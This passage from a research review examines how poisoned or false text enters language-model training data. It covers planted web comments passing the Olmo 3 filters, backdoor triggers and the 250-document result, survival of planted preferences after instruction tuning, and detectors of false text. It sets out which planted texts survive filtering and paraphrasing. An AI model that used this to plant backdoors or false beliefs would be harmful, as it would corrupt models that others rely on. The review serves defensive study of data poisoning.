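Stricter deduplication would not easily solve this, because ordinary corpora contain many near-copies. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in The Pile had at least one other version that differed by no more than four tokens. A filter that removed all such text would also remove a lot of harmless material.

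The follow-up also raises a doubt about what the models learned from the Heritage Pie articles. In it, Shilov and de Montjoye describe memorisation as "predominantly syntactic rather than semantic", meaning it depends more on shared wording than on shared meaning. Cui and colleagues suppose that their models memorise the concept. But nearly every article has to contain the words "Heritage Pie", "Argentina", "pheasant", "okra" and "papaya", and a model that merely associated the name with the other four words could pass both the loss test and the quiz. The quiz is a direct probe, so to measure belief depth, the researchers would have had to ask something the articles don't state, such as whether a vegetarian could eat the pie.

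### A pie with no true recipe

Heritage Pie establishes only one of the three properties of false text, surface fit. None of the filters checks truth, and there is no correct recipe that the articles could get wrong. A model can learn that the pie comes from Argentina without having to give up anything it learned before. This suits an ownership mark, because the owner wants a signal that doesn't interfere with anything else. *SentinelRAG* (2026), which plants invented facts in the document collections that chatbots search, likewise reports that fictitious entities become less entangled with real knowledge. Because the invented facts about the pie don't conflict with what a model already knows, the Heritage Pie result can't be carried over to falsehoods that contradict known facts.

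A judge that checked whether claims were true might detect these marks more easily than it would the Pear Lantern Fair. One of the sample articles calls Heritage Pie a beloved national treat that dates from the 19th century, and a dish like that would appear in old recipes and on restaurant menus. The invented building, Velmora Tower, would be even easier to detect, because its articles attribute it to Oscar Niemeyer, a real architect whose buildings are well documented. Cui and colleagues did not try such a judge, so it is unknown how many of the articles it would have rejected.

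The experiment also provides little evidence about internal consistency. The researchers fixed the four details before any writing began, so they were the same in every article. This is an improvement on the medical articles, which had nothing to make them agree, and it is a simple way for a teacher model to produce thousands of texts that support one another on a few points. The articles could still differ on everything else. Most of the published samples call the pie a dessert, but one written as a social media post calls it savoury. Cui and colleagues read 200 articles to look for harmful content and report no check for contradictions. They also never trained a model on a set in which half the articles named Argentina and half named Chile, so the experiment can't show whether the agreement helped.

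An owner may be able to mark text without adding a falsehood. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make small edits that preserve a text's meaning but cause randomly chosen pairs of words to appear together more often. They could detect the mark from a model's output alone when the marked text was less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens. With invented facts, anyone who asks a model trained on the marked text about Argentinian desserts could be told about the invented pie, although Cui and colleagues argue that their invented facts affect data quality only for people who take the text without permission.

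## How much planted text survives a web data pipeline

The articles on Heritage Pie passed three filters in a small sample of text, but a real pipeline has many more steps, and any of them can remove a planted text. Graf and colleagues estimated the combined effect of these steps by simulating planted reader comments on ordinary web pages and following them through the open pipeline used for the Olmo 3 models. They estimated that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training corpus.

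### From the page to the corpus

The estimate multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the comment got through the step before:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 snapshot of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words in stored copies of these pages, without posting anything on live websites. When they ran the usual software for extracting readable text, the planted comment survived 71.9% of the time. The pages then went through three filters. The table applies each survival rate to 100,000 crawled pages.

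| Step | Share that survives | Pages left (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rules on web address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| Language filter (English only) | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying the figures for the separate steps gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, and rounding can't account for the difference.

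The filters removed most of the planted comments, probably because of the pages they were on. The filters accept or reject whole pages, and a few dozen words seldom change the result. The developers of Olmo 3 kept 15.4% of all their web documents after the rules and the language filter. In the simulation, the same kinds of filter kept 11.6% of the pages with planted comments, which is not much lower. The language filter presumably removed many pages because they weren't in English. A developer building a multilingual model would keep many of those pages. Without the language filter, the 5.5% would rise to 13.6% if the other two rates stayed the same.

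Graf and colleagues also ran the filters on the pages with their original comments, and 7.2% survived, compared with 5.5% with planted comments. They conclude that planted comments have no significant effect on filtering. That may be slightly too strong, since the survival rate was about a quarter lower with planted comments. The figures for the earlier steps imply that roughly 4,400 pages reached the filters. If both percentages come from all of those pages, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. But even if the planted comments made the filters remove more pages, the filters would have removed more than nine in ten of these pages anyway.

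Deduplication made no difference in the simulation by Graf and colleagues, but when the Olmo 3 developers prepared their corpus, it removed three quarters of the documents that reached this step. The difference is probably because the simulation sampled a single snapshot, while the Olmo 3 developers combined 104, which often contained the same page. If deduplication keeps one version of such a page, a planted comment is lost whenever that version is older than the comment. The 0.13% figure does not account for these losses.

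Graf and colleagues acknowledge that their first figure could also be too high because it doesn't account for website owners' protections. Some sites accept comments only from registered users, some block automated posts, and some have moderators who delete junk before a crawler arrives. They also tested only one pipeline, and the crawlers and filters of commercial developers may let through more planted text or less.

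They compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 corpus. The comparison is loose because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus, while the 0.067% is a share of the finished corpus. A planted comment also adds only a few dozen words to someone else's page, whereas a Wikipedia article is a whole document. Finally, the comparison assumes that every page with comments contains a planted one.

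How much planted text survives depends heavily on where it appears on the page. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million automated advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no advertising text in any of them, because the crawler saves a page before its advertisements load.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from one Russian influence operation during 2023. The researchers gave opening sentences from the pages to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with training data up to December 2023, but could not get it to reproduce the rest. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording. The result is consistent with both explanations, but it shows that a page's presence in a public archive is weak evidence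 that a model learned from it.

### Rewriting removes gibberish and keeps claims

Graf and colleagues tested how rewriting by a language model affects planted text. They planted four kinds of text in pages that had already passed every filter, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase the pages one paragraph at a time in the style of an encyclopedia.

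Random characters placed after a trigger survived in 1.2% of the pages, and instructions repeated word for word survived in 1.0%. A third kind of planted text paired a trigger with an answer that a safe model should refuse to give. The answer's content survived in 70.0% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%, so most of these backdoors would have lost the cue that activates them. The fourth kind, a plain claim that one brand is better than another, survived in 65.3%.

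Paraphrasing changes wording but keeps meaning, so it destroys planted text that depends on an exact string but mostly preserves false statements in ordinary English. If a developer paraphrased every page, the 0.13% would fall only to about 0.09% for such statements.

Rewriting could even make the claims harder to find. In nearly half of the pages where the claim survived, it had lost its question-and-answer layout and become part of the surrounding prose. The same claim would also be worded differently on different pages, and varied wording got the Heritage Pie articles past deduplication. Graf and colleagues did not run the rewritten pages through the filters again, so nobody has measured this effect.

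The test used brand preferences, which give a rewriting model nothing obvious to correct. GPT-4o-mini might well have corrected or dropped a sentence naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. It would probably treat a sentence about an invented village fair more like the brand claims.

### What remains after instruction tuning

To test whether such text affects a model, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. They used three pairs of competitors: two carmakers, two aircraft manufacturers and two vaccine makers. For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges favouring one side, planted 40 in the training data of a separate set of models and kept 20 for testing. The test compares the probability a model gives a sentence favouring the planted side with the probability it gives the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference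 would score 50%. Control models of the same size, trained without planted text, scored between 52% and 55%.

They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data, a step called instruction tuning. The table gives the difference from the matched control in percentage points, at the lowest and highest poisoning rates.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
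|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, every model clearly favored the planted side, and at the highest poisoning rate the shift was about 20 points at every model size. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. Planting a hundred times as much text made almost no difference to the two largest models after tuning. Their remaining shift of one to three points may be a small effect of the poisoning or noise, since each score comes from 20 test questions per pair and the paper reports no repeat runs.

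The table covers exchanges labelled "User" and "Assistant", which a filter could easily find. Graf and colleagues also tested versions without labels, which look most like ordinary web text. Before tuning, these worked about as well, with shifts of 17 to 20 points. After tuning, they had no measurable effect on the two largest models, with shifts of +0.1 and −0.3 points.

Tuning may not have erased the preference. The researchers tested each model in the same format as its planted text before tuning, but in chat format afterwards. The preference could therefore remain in a model without appearing in chat. That would make little difference to someone using the chatbot, but an auditor who tested only in chat format could miss the poisoning, and a later round of training might make the preference reappear.

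The planted text was also unusually repetitive. Forty exchanges of about 50 tokens each total about 2,000 tokens, so the smallest model must have trained on each exchange about a dozen times even at the lowest rate, and the largest model more than 20,000 times at the highest rate. Real planted comments would be unlikely to be repeated this often in a corpus.

Zhang and colleagues' earlier belief manipulation experiment had a more worrying result, because the planted preference outlasted fine-tuning. Their models were larger, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and were fine-tuned twice, once on example conversations and once on pairs of better and worse answers. The effect appeared in both product comparisons and false factual ones, and the researchers saw no clear relationship with model size. They report the results only in charts.

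A larger dose can't explain why the effect lasted longer in Zhang and colleagues' models. They evidently divided 0.1% of 100 billion tokens among 100 pairs, or about a million tokens per pair. At the same 0.1% rate, the largest model in the later study had about 52 million tokens on a single pair and kept little of the preference. The format is a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues wrote their planted text in the chat layouts of five existing models, so it closely resembled the conversations they tested with. The fine-tuning data also differed between the studies, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

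The two studies are good evidence that planted claims can shift a model during pretraining, but their results differ on how much of the shift remains in a finished chatbot. Only Zhang and colleagues tested plainly false claims, so the later result may not apply to false facts.

### The 250 documents

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, totaling about 420,000 tokens, to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. The number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the training data. The same was true of a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, and of one planted during fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

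These experiments all used a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic fine-tuning. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes the attacks as simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour and says earlier work found more complex behaviours harder to plant.

The idea that the amount of planted text matters more than its share may extend beyond backdoors. The figures from Graf and colleagues fit it rather well, since a tenfold difference in share mattered little when the amount was about the same. The team trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 709-million-parameter model had about 284,000 planted tokens at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, and the 65-million-parameter model had 260,000 at 0.01%. The shifts before tuning were +11.1 and +9.5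 points, respectively. At ten times those rates, they were +17.6 and +18.6.

But these were brand preferences, and a corpus doesn't settle which carmaker is better. The shift also grew gradually with the amount of planted text, with no sign of a threshold.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) tested false facts, which compete with a correct answer, in continued pretraining with different ratios of false text. Models gave the false answer more often as the ratio rose, but the rate was only between 55% and about 64% even when 90% or all of the text was false. When all of it was false, a shift became visible after roughly 100,000 tokens, so a small amount of false text can be enough if there is no true text to compete with it. These conditions are very different from those of a corpus with 250 false documents among many correct ones.

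In the same experiment, however, concrete facts that appear often in ordinary text shifted more than specialised ones, although earlier training presumably included far more examples of them. True text from earlier training therefore may not protect a fact very well once the later text is mostly false.

### How the number spread

Several articles nevertheless apply the 250 figure to false information. DFRLab's report on propaganda states that 250 documents are enough to "compromise the answers" of large and highly capable models. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* states that fewer than 300 files can "mislead" a model, without mentioning that the result was gibberish. Nolan (2025), writing for Fortune, includes the trigger but describes the behaviour more broadly as anything unexpected or harmful.

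Search Engine Journal's *AI Poisoning* warns companies about false claims that a product failed its safety tests, and advises them to stop suspicious activity before it reaches "that magic number of 250". It also acknowledges that much of this is hypothetical, and that someone who wanted a model to say the moon is made of cheese would have to compete with a vast amount of legitimate text.

Posting a document online doesn't by itself put it in a training corpus, as the simulated comments show. Anthropic likewise describes access to the training data as the attacker's main limit. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the gibberish correctly but says that attackers "need only to post" 250 documents online to affect a model of any size. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data and tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

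Graf and colleagues more carefully describe 250 as a figure for backdoors, but they still use it as the benchmark for how much surviving text would be dangerous. Their planted comments were fluent claims about brands, which no one has shown to work at that number. Gibberish does work at that number, but it almost never survived rewriting.

### Defences in the pipeline

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the pipeline, none of which they tested. The first is comment-aware extraction. Current software turns a page into one block of text, so a filter can't tell the article from the comments below it. Software that kept them apart could drop the comments or filter them separately. Dropping them would be the simplest defence against this kind of planting, but it would also remove useful explanations and corrections written by readers. Developers value some of that writing. The trusted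 examples for the Olmo 3 quality classifier, for instance, included answers from a Reddit forum.

The second proposal uses provenance, meaning where a text came from and who could have added to it. A developer could give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account, or flag them for inspection. Alber and colleagues sorted the collections in The Pile in a similar way. If applied to whole pages, this defence would penalise a careful article because its site allows open comments, so it would work better with software that separates articles from comments.

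The third is to compare snapshots of the same page. Common Crawl revisits many pages, and a developer could flag those with new comments since the last visit. New comments are normal on a popular page, so a flag would justify a closer look but would not prove poisoning. Comparing many pages would be more informative, because similar claims appearing on unrelated sites between two snapshots would be much more suspicious than one new comment.

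Anthropic argues that defenders have a timing advantage because the attacker has to choose the planted text before the developer inspects the data. Archived snapshots help defenders use this advantage because they preserve earlier versions of a page. But a developer who doesn't know which claims to look for may still miss planted text in the archive. Graf and colleagues say that removing its effects after training may require retraining the model from scratch.

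All three proposals deal with text that strangers add to someone else's page. They wouldn't help when the owner of a website writes the falsehood as the main article, as someone could with the Pear Lantern Fair. Detecting that falsehood would require examining the article itself.

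## Tests of detectors on machine-written falsehoods

Several experiments have tested whether people or language models can recognise a false article by reading it. The best current models catch far more machine-written falsehoods than older ones did, but some of them also label one in five true celebrity stories as false. A training corpus contains so many true documents that even a detector with a much lower error rate would flag far more true documents than planted ones.

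### The 2023 comparison

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, tested whether machine-written misinformation is harder to spot than human-written misinformation. They took political stories that fact-checkers had found false, had ChatGPT write new versions with roughly the same meaning, and showed both to the same ten people. The readers recognised 40.7% of the human-written stories as false, and between 21.4% and 38.4% of the machine-written versions, depending on how ChatGPT had produced them. GPT-4, then a leading model, recognised 48.6% of the human-written stories and between 22.0% and 41.7% of the machine-written versions. It recognised only about one in 20 false celebrity stories, whether human-written or machine-written.

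Every item in the experiment was false, so a reader who called everything false would have scored 100%. The scores don't measure how well anyone tells false text from true, or how often readers mistake true text for false. The comparison between the two kinds of writing is more reliable, because the same readers judged both. But Chen and Shu checked whether the versions had similar meanings mainly by comparing embeddings, which could easily miss a dropped detail. Some versions may have been harder to spot because they left out an absurd claim.

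### Current models as judges

Newer judges catch far more false text. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, generated 6,798 fake news articles from claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined. Their results imply that, across the whole set, GPT-4o caught about 10% of the articles, GPT-5.1 about 60% and Gemini 3 Flash about 77%. This set has no true articles either, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from newer models being readier to call any article false.

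The labels in such a set are also correct only if the generating model actually wrote something false. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models write misleading narratives about health, elections, finance and other subjects, and a model acting as judge kept those that seemed credible and worth sharing. Two people checked 150 of the remaining texts and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false, though they often disagreed about whether a text was true or unverifiable. Three smaller models then rated the generated texts only 0.4 to 0.6 points below genuine information on a seven-point scale. Most of the checked texts were true, so this small gap doesn't show that the models are poor at detecting falsehoods.

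The best evidence on false alarms comes from tests on real journalism. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models to judge 1,421 true celebrity stories and 379 true reports on public affairs from one dataset, without giving them any outside evidence. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the celebrity stories and 12.1% of the other reports fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had very low false-alarm rates, but a low rate is only useful if the model also catches fakes. DeepSeek caught 51.3% of 347 fake celebrity stories, so it was only about three times as likely to call a fake celebrity story fake as a true one.

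Accuracy on a balanced test doesn't show this trade-off. For example, *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 596 Chinese news items that appeared after the model's training data ended. The model classified 74.5% correctly with a single prompt, and 83.9% when several copies of it argued the case. Since 57% of the items were real, a program that always answered "real" would have scored 57% without detecting any false items.

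### Origin, truth and intent

A detector may be used to check whether a machine wrote a text, whether the text is false, or whether someone planted it to influence a model. A text can have almost any combination of these properties.

| Text | Machine-written | False | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist's page with the wrong date for a battle | No | Yes | No |
| A real village's fair notice, drafted with a chatbot | Yes | No | No |
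| An article about Heritage Pie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate but one-sided articles that a lobbyist writes to sway a model | No | No | Yes |

*Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that older detectors disproportionately labelled machine-written news as fake even when it was true, probably because they had learned to recognise a writing style. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged the truth of machine-written items more accurately than their origin. They judged truth correctly 65.8% of the time for true items and 75.1% for fake ones, but recognised the same items as machine-written only 44.6% and 58.6% of the time.

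In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people gave machine-written and human-written news almost the same ratings when judging whether a person or a machine had written it. But about 98% of the items were machine-written, so the comparison rests on very little human writing.

Models can now recognise machine-written text very accurately. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, detected 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, performed about as well.

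Filtering out machine-written text would have been useful a few years ago, when fluent machine-written text was rare on the web. Much of it is now legitimate, because developers deliberately train on synthetic documents and people use chatbots for everyday writing. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a count by Pangram's developer in which 21% of the 75,800 peer reviews for a large machine learning conference were flagged as entirely machine-written.

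Suppose a corpus of 10 million documents contains 100 planted ones, all machine-written. If people wrote the rest, a detector with Gemini 4 Carbon's error rates would flag 97 planted documents and about 1,000 others, so roughly one flag in 11 would mark a planted document. If 5% of the corpus were harmless machine-written text, the same detector would correctly flag another 485,000 documents as machine-written, and only about one flag in 5,000 would mark a planted document. The detector would also miss any falsehood written by a person.

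### Evidence from outside the document

A judge can do better by comparing a claim with retrieved documents. This works well for settled facts such as the capital of France, but less well for news, as Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *LiveFact*. They had a model write 4,392 claims about 737 events from November 2025, split roughly equally between real, fake and ambiguous, and had people check them. GPT-5.2 chose the right label 47.6% of the time when given evidence published at least three days before the event, compared with 33% for guessing. It chose the right label 77.3% of the time when given evidence from up to three days after the event.

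Models should withhold judgement when evidence is missing, so Xu and colleagues also scored the early answers with "ambiguous" as the correct label wherever a human expert could not yet have decided. GPT-5.2 scored 80.7%, which is unimpressive given that 84% of the claims now had that label. Llama-3.3-70B, an older Meta model, scored 23.7% because it kept giving firm verdicts.

A developer preparing a corpus has more time to check claims than a newsroom does, since many pages are months old before training begins. Waiting helps with claims about prominent events, but a new scientific finding may have no independent replication for years, and nobody will publish a correction about the Pear Lantern Fair. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025), models could not assess 16% to 52% of one group of claims, depending on the setup.

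*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) describes a judge that treated a lack of evidence as proof that a story was false. The same mistake caused many false alarms in the medical knowledge graph. Another judge, which had no outside evidence, treated unusual but real events as suspect and 29 February 2024 as a date that didn't exist.

Corroboration means checking whether several independent sources make the same claim. Independence matters much more than the number of sources. If three local websites each had a 1 in 20 chance of reporting a given false event, and their errors were unrelated, all three would report it only once in 8,000 cases. If all three copied the same press release, the chance of all three reporting it would still be 1 in 20. Five planted articles about the Pear Lantern Fair likewise count as one source, even if they all agree.

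Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026), in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, recommend looking for several authoritative sources and flagging subjects discussed mostly on little-known sites. They offer this as advice, without measurements. This rule would probably flag the invented fair, but also some early reports that are true. Lai recalls that the celebrity site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death almost an hour before the television networks confirmed it.

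Loth and colleagues recommend, but did not test, establishing provenance with cryptographic records such as C2PA, a standard for attaching a verifiable history to content when someone creates it. Such a record can show that a newspaper published an article and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the article is true. The owner of a website about Nether Quillow could sign every page. Most existing web text has no such record, so a developer who required one would lose most of the corpus. Provenance is more useful for checking whether sources are independent. If all five articles about the fair come from sites with one owner, they should count as one source.

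Tracing starts with a suspicious answer from a model and works back to the training documents that may have caused it. The simplest method is to search the corpus for the wording or names in the answer. Another is to estimate how much the answer would change if a particular document were missing from training, but this takes far more computation. Searching for "Heritage Pie" would find the planted articles immediately, because each one has to include the name, but a search for a common operation would return thousands of medical papers, and the planted ones would not stand out.

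A match also doesn't prove that the document is false, or even that it caused the answer. A model might give a false answer by combining several true pages badly. Outsiders usually can't search for matches in the training data of the most capable models because, as Desai and colleagues note, those corpora are closed.

### One hundred planted documents among ten million

Even a very good check produces mostly false alarms when planted documents are rare. Its precision, or share of correct flags, is

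$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where π is the share of documents that are planted, r is the share of planted documents that the check catches, and f is the share of other documents that it wrongly flags. Take the corpus of 10 million documents with 100 planted ones, and a check that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds 99 planted documents and raises 99,999 false alarms, so about one flag in 1,000 is correct.

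The table shows what happens if the auditor runs further checks with the same error rates on only the documents already flagged, or can narrow the search to 20,000 documents on one subject that include all the planted ones.

| Documents examined | Independent checks | Planted documents found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 2 | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
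| 10 million | 3 | 97 | 10 | 91% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 99 | 199 | 33% |
| 20,000 | 2 | 98 | 2 | 98% |

These error rates are optimistic. At the rates Lai measured for DeepSeek on celebrity news, one pass over the 10 million documents would find 51 planted ones and raise 1.75 million false alarms. Small tests also can't establish that a detector is good enough. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero, another detector of machine-written text, made no false alarms on 200 human-written texts. A detector with a true rate of about 1.5% could get the same result, yet it would raise 150,000 false alarms in this corpus.

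A second check helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. The same model tends to repeat its errors. When Lai reran DeepSeek on the 249 true celebrity stories it had called fake, it called 155 of them fake again. At that rate, a second run would leave about 62,000 of the 100,000 false alarms, whereas an independent check would leave 1,000. A different model may not be independent enough, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had similar weaknesses. A better second check would use different information, such as whether the claim appeared on several unrelated sites in the same week.

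People could review the flagged documents, but 100,000 of them at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. Reviewers would also tire. Loth and colleagues saw accuracy decline after about 30 items. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) reports that fatigue lowered the detection of fakes by 10.2 percentage points and that greater suspicion didn't make people more accurate.

Cost limits the automatic checks too. Desai and colleagues put the cost of judging authorship with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, at $27 per 1,000 documents. At that price, judging 10 million documents would cost $270,000, and judging the 9.7 billion web documents left after deduplication for Olmo 3 would cost about $260 million. Checking truth against outside evidence would probably cost more, because the model would also have to read the evidence.

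Narrowing the search to one subject costs less and produces fewer false alarms, but the auditor has to know which subject to search. A suspicious answer from the model can suggest one. Without that clue, an auditor who picked 20,000 documents at random would have about a one in five chance of including at least one planted document.

A narrow subject also allows more specific tests. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes some that researchers developed to find errors and fraud in scientific papers. One of them, GRIM, checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, their total must be a whole number, so the average can be 3.45 or 3.50 but not 3.47. This test needs no outside source and can expose an impossible figure in a study that nobody has tried to replicate. It cannot detect an invented study whose numbers are possible, and *TAB-AUDIT*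 notes that researchers did not design such tests for papers written entirely by a model.

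## Consistent and random errors in models trained from scratch

False text that gets past every detector may still do little harm if models trained on both true and false text favour the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on mathematics, where a program can check every answer. The larger models slightly favoured correct answers over random errors. With one exception, they showed no preference for correct answers over errors that all followed one false rule.

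### Every problem solved twice

The training text contained step-by-step solutions to 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random slips, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. One rule expands a(b + c) as ab + c, so 3(2x + 5) always becomes 6x + 5.

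Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch on these texts, so the models started with no knowledge of mathematics. Correct and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same layout, which meant they differed mainly in the errors.

The main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability that a trained model gives to all the solutions on a list:

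$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The list contains the correct solution and every wrong one that the error-writing program could have produced for that problem. With random errors, there were 12 wrong solutions per problem on average. A model that copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of its probability, no matter how it divided the rest among the wrong ones, so only a share above 50% indicates a preference for the truth.

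### Why comparing pairs misleads

Most earlier work used a simpler test, which counts how often the correct answer is more probable than a single wrong answer. This test works only if there is one possible wrong answer.

Suppose a corpus contains two false rules, and a model can't tell which one the writer applied to a problem. If the model copies the training frequencies, it gives 50% to the correct answer and 25% to each wrong one. The correct answer is then twice as likely as either wrong answer, so the model gets a perfect score on a test that compares them in pairs. But the model has no preference for the truth, since it gives half its probability to wrong answers. Krestnikov calls this effect mass splitting.

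The correct answer can win many more pairs without gaining a larger share of the probability. In 3.5-million-parameter models, it won 47.0% of pairs and had a 47.9% share when the corpus contained one false rule per type of problem. When there were two false rules per type and each wrong answer followed one of them at random, the correct answer won 79.1% of pairs, but its share was 47.8%. With ten rules, it won 90.1% of pairs and its share fell to 38.7%. That drop is partly a side effect of the measure, which includes more stray probability as the list of wrong answers grows.

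Mass splitting does matter to someone using a model, because a chatbot usually gives its most probable answer. If the errors are scattered, the wrong answers split their share of the probability, and the correct answer can be the most probable one with less than half of the total. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems and those trained on the false rules solved 35.5%. Scattered errors therefore do less damage to the answers users see, even where the model has no bias toward the truth.

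### A small preference against random errors

The table gives the results for the corpus in which every problem appeared twice. The last column includes only problems whose correct and wrong solutions were equally long.

| Parameters | Random errors, pairs won by the truth | Random errors, share | False rule, share | False rule, share at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
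| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

With random errors, the pair test suggests a strong preference for the truth at every size, but the share is above 50% only in the largest model. The low shares in the smaller models don't mean that they preferred errors, since a small model can score low because of weak arithmetic. A 3.5-million-parameter model trained on a similar corpus without errors gave the correct answer a share of only 64.1% because it had not learned the arithmetic well. An 86-million-parameter model trained the same way reached 99.7%.

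Krestnikov found a similar preference in a second corpus, where each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution. The share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and rose to 59.4% at 86 million. It was 56.3% for a model with 418 million parameters and a newer architecture.

The preference may be smaller than these figures suggest. The list contains only wrong solutions that the error-writing program could produce, but a model can make other mistakes. If a model gives 50% to the correct solution, 35% to wrong ones on the list and 15% to wrong ones that aren't, the share would be 50 / 85, or 58.8%, although the model splits its probability evenly between right and wrong. The models trained without errors can't rule this out, because their training data had no errors for them to imitate imperfectly. Krestnikov acknowledges that the share leaves out everything not on the list,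 and that a good score from a model trained without errors doesn't exclude a bias in models trained on contradictions.

With a single false rule, each problem has only one wrong solution, so probability can't be split among several wrong solutions. The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were on average about half a character shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable. In the second corpus, where length had less effect, the share was 50.1% at 86 million parameters. The 418-million-parameter model had a share of 49.7%. None of these models favored the true rule over a consistent false one.

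### What counts as consistent

The false rules were consistent only in the sense that a model that had learned a rule could work out the wrong answer from the problem. The rules did not have to agree with each other. In a side experiment, Krestnikov made one false rule overshoot every addition by one and another undershoot every subtraction by two, so adding a number and then subtracting it would not return the starting number. The correct answer still beat the false one in only 49.0% of pairs, about the same as with other false rules.

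The experiment used only small models, with 3.5 million parameters, and the pair test, but it is a reason not to equate predictability with internal consistency. Several articles could all date the Pear Lantern Fair to October but give conflicting accounts of how the village got its name. The result suggests that a model would still learn the date.

Another side experiment tested whether a consistent error is weaker when it has to fit with other mathematics. Krestnikov added checks to the problems that depended on a different type of mathematics. The correct answer then won 70.9% of pairs in the 3.5-million-parameter models and 60.5% in the 86-million-parameter ones, compared with 47.2% and 51.4% without the checks. Poor fit with known facts may weaken a falsehood, even a perfectly regular one. But Krestnikov didn't measure the share here, so some of the gain could come from mass splitting.

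### When false answers are in the majority

With one false rule, the models followed the majority. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule and 40% were correct, the false answer won 72% of pairs. When the split was 80 to 20, it won 90%. These figures come only from the 3.5-million-parameter models and the pair test. The test is reliable here, though, because each problem had only one wrong answer.

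Random errors had much less effect when they were in the majority. For 86-million-parameter models, Krestnikov increased the number of different wrong solutions per problem from one to two, and then to four.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share if the model copied frequencies | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

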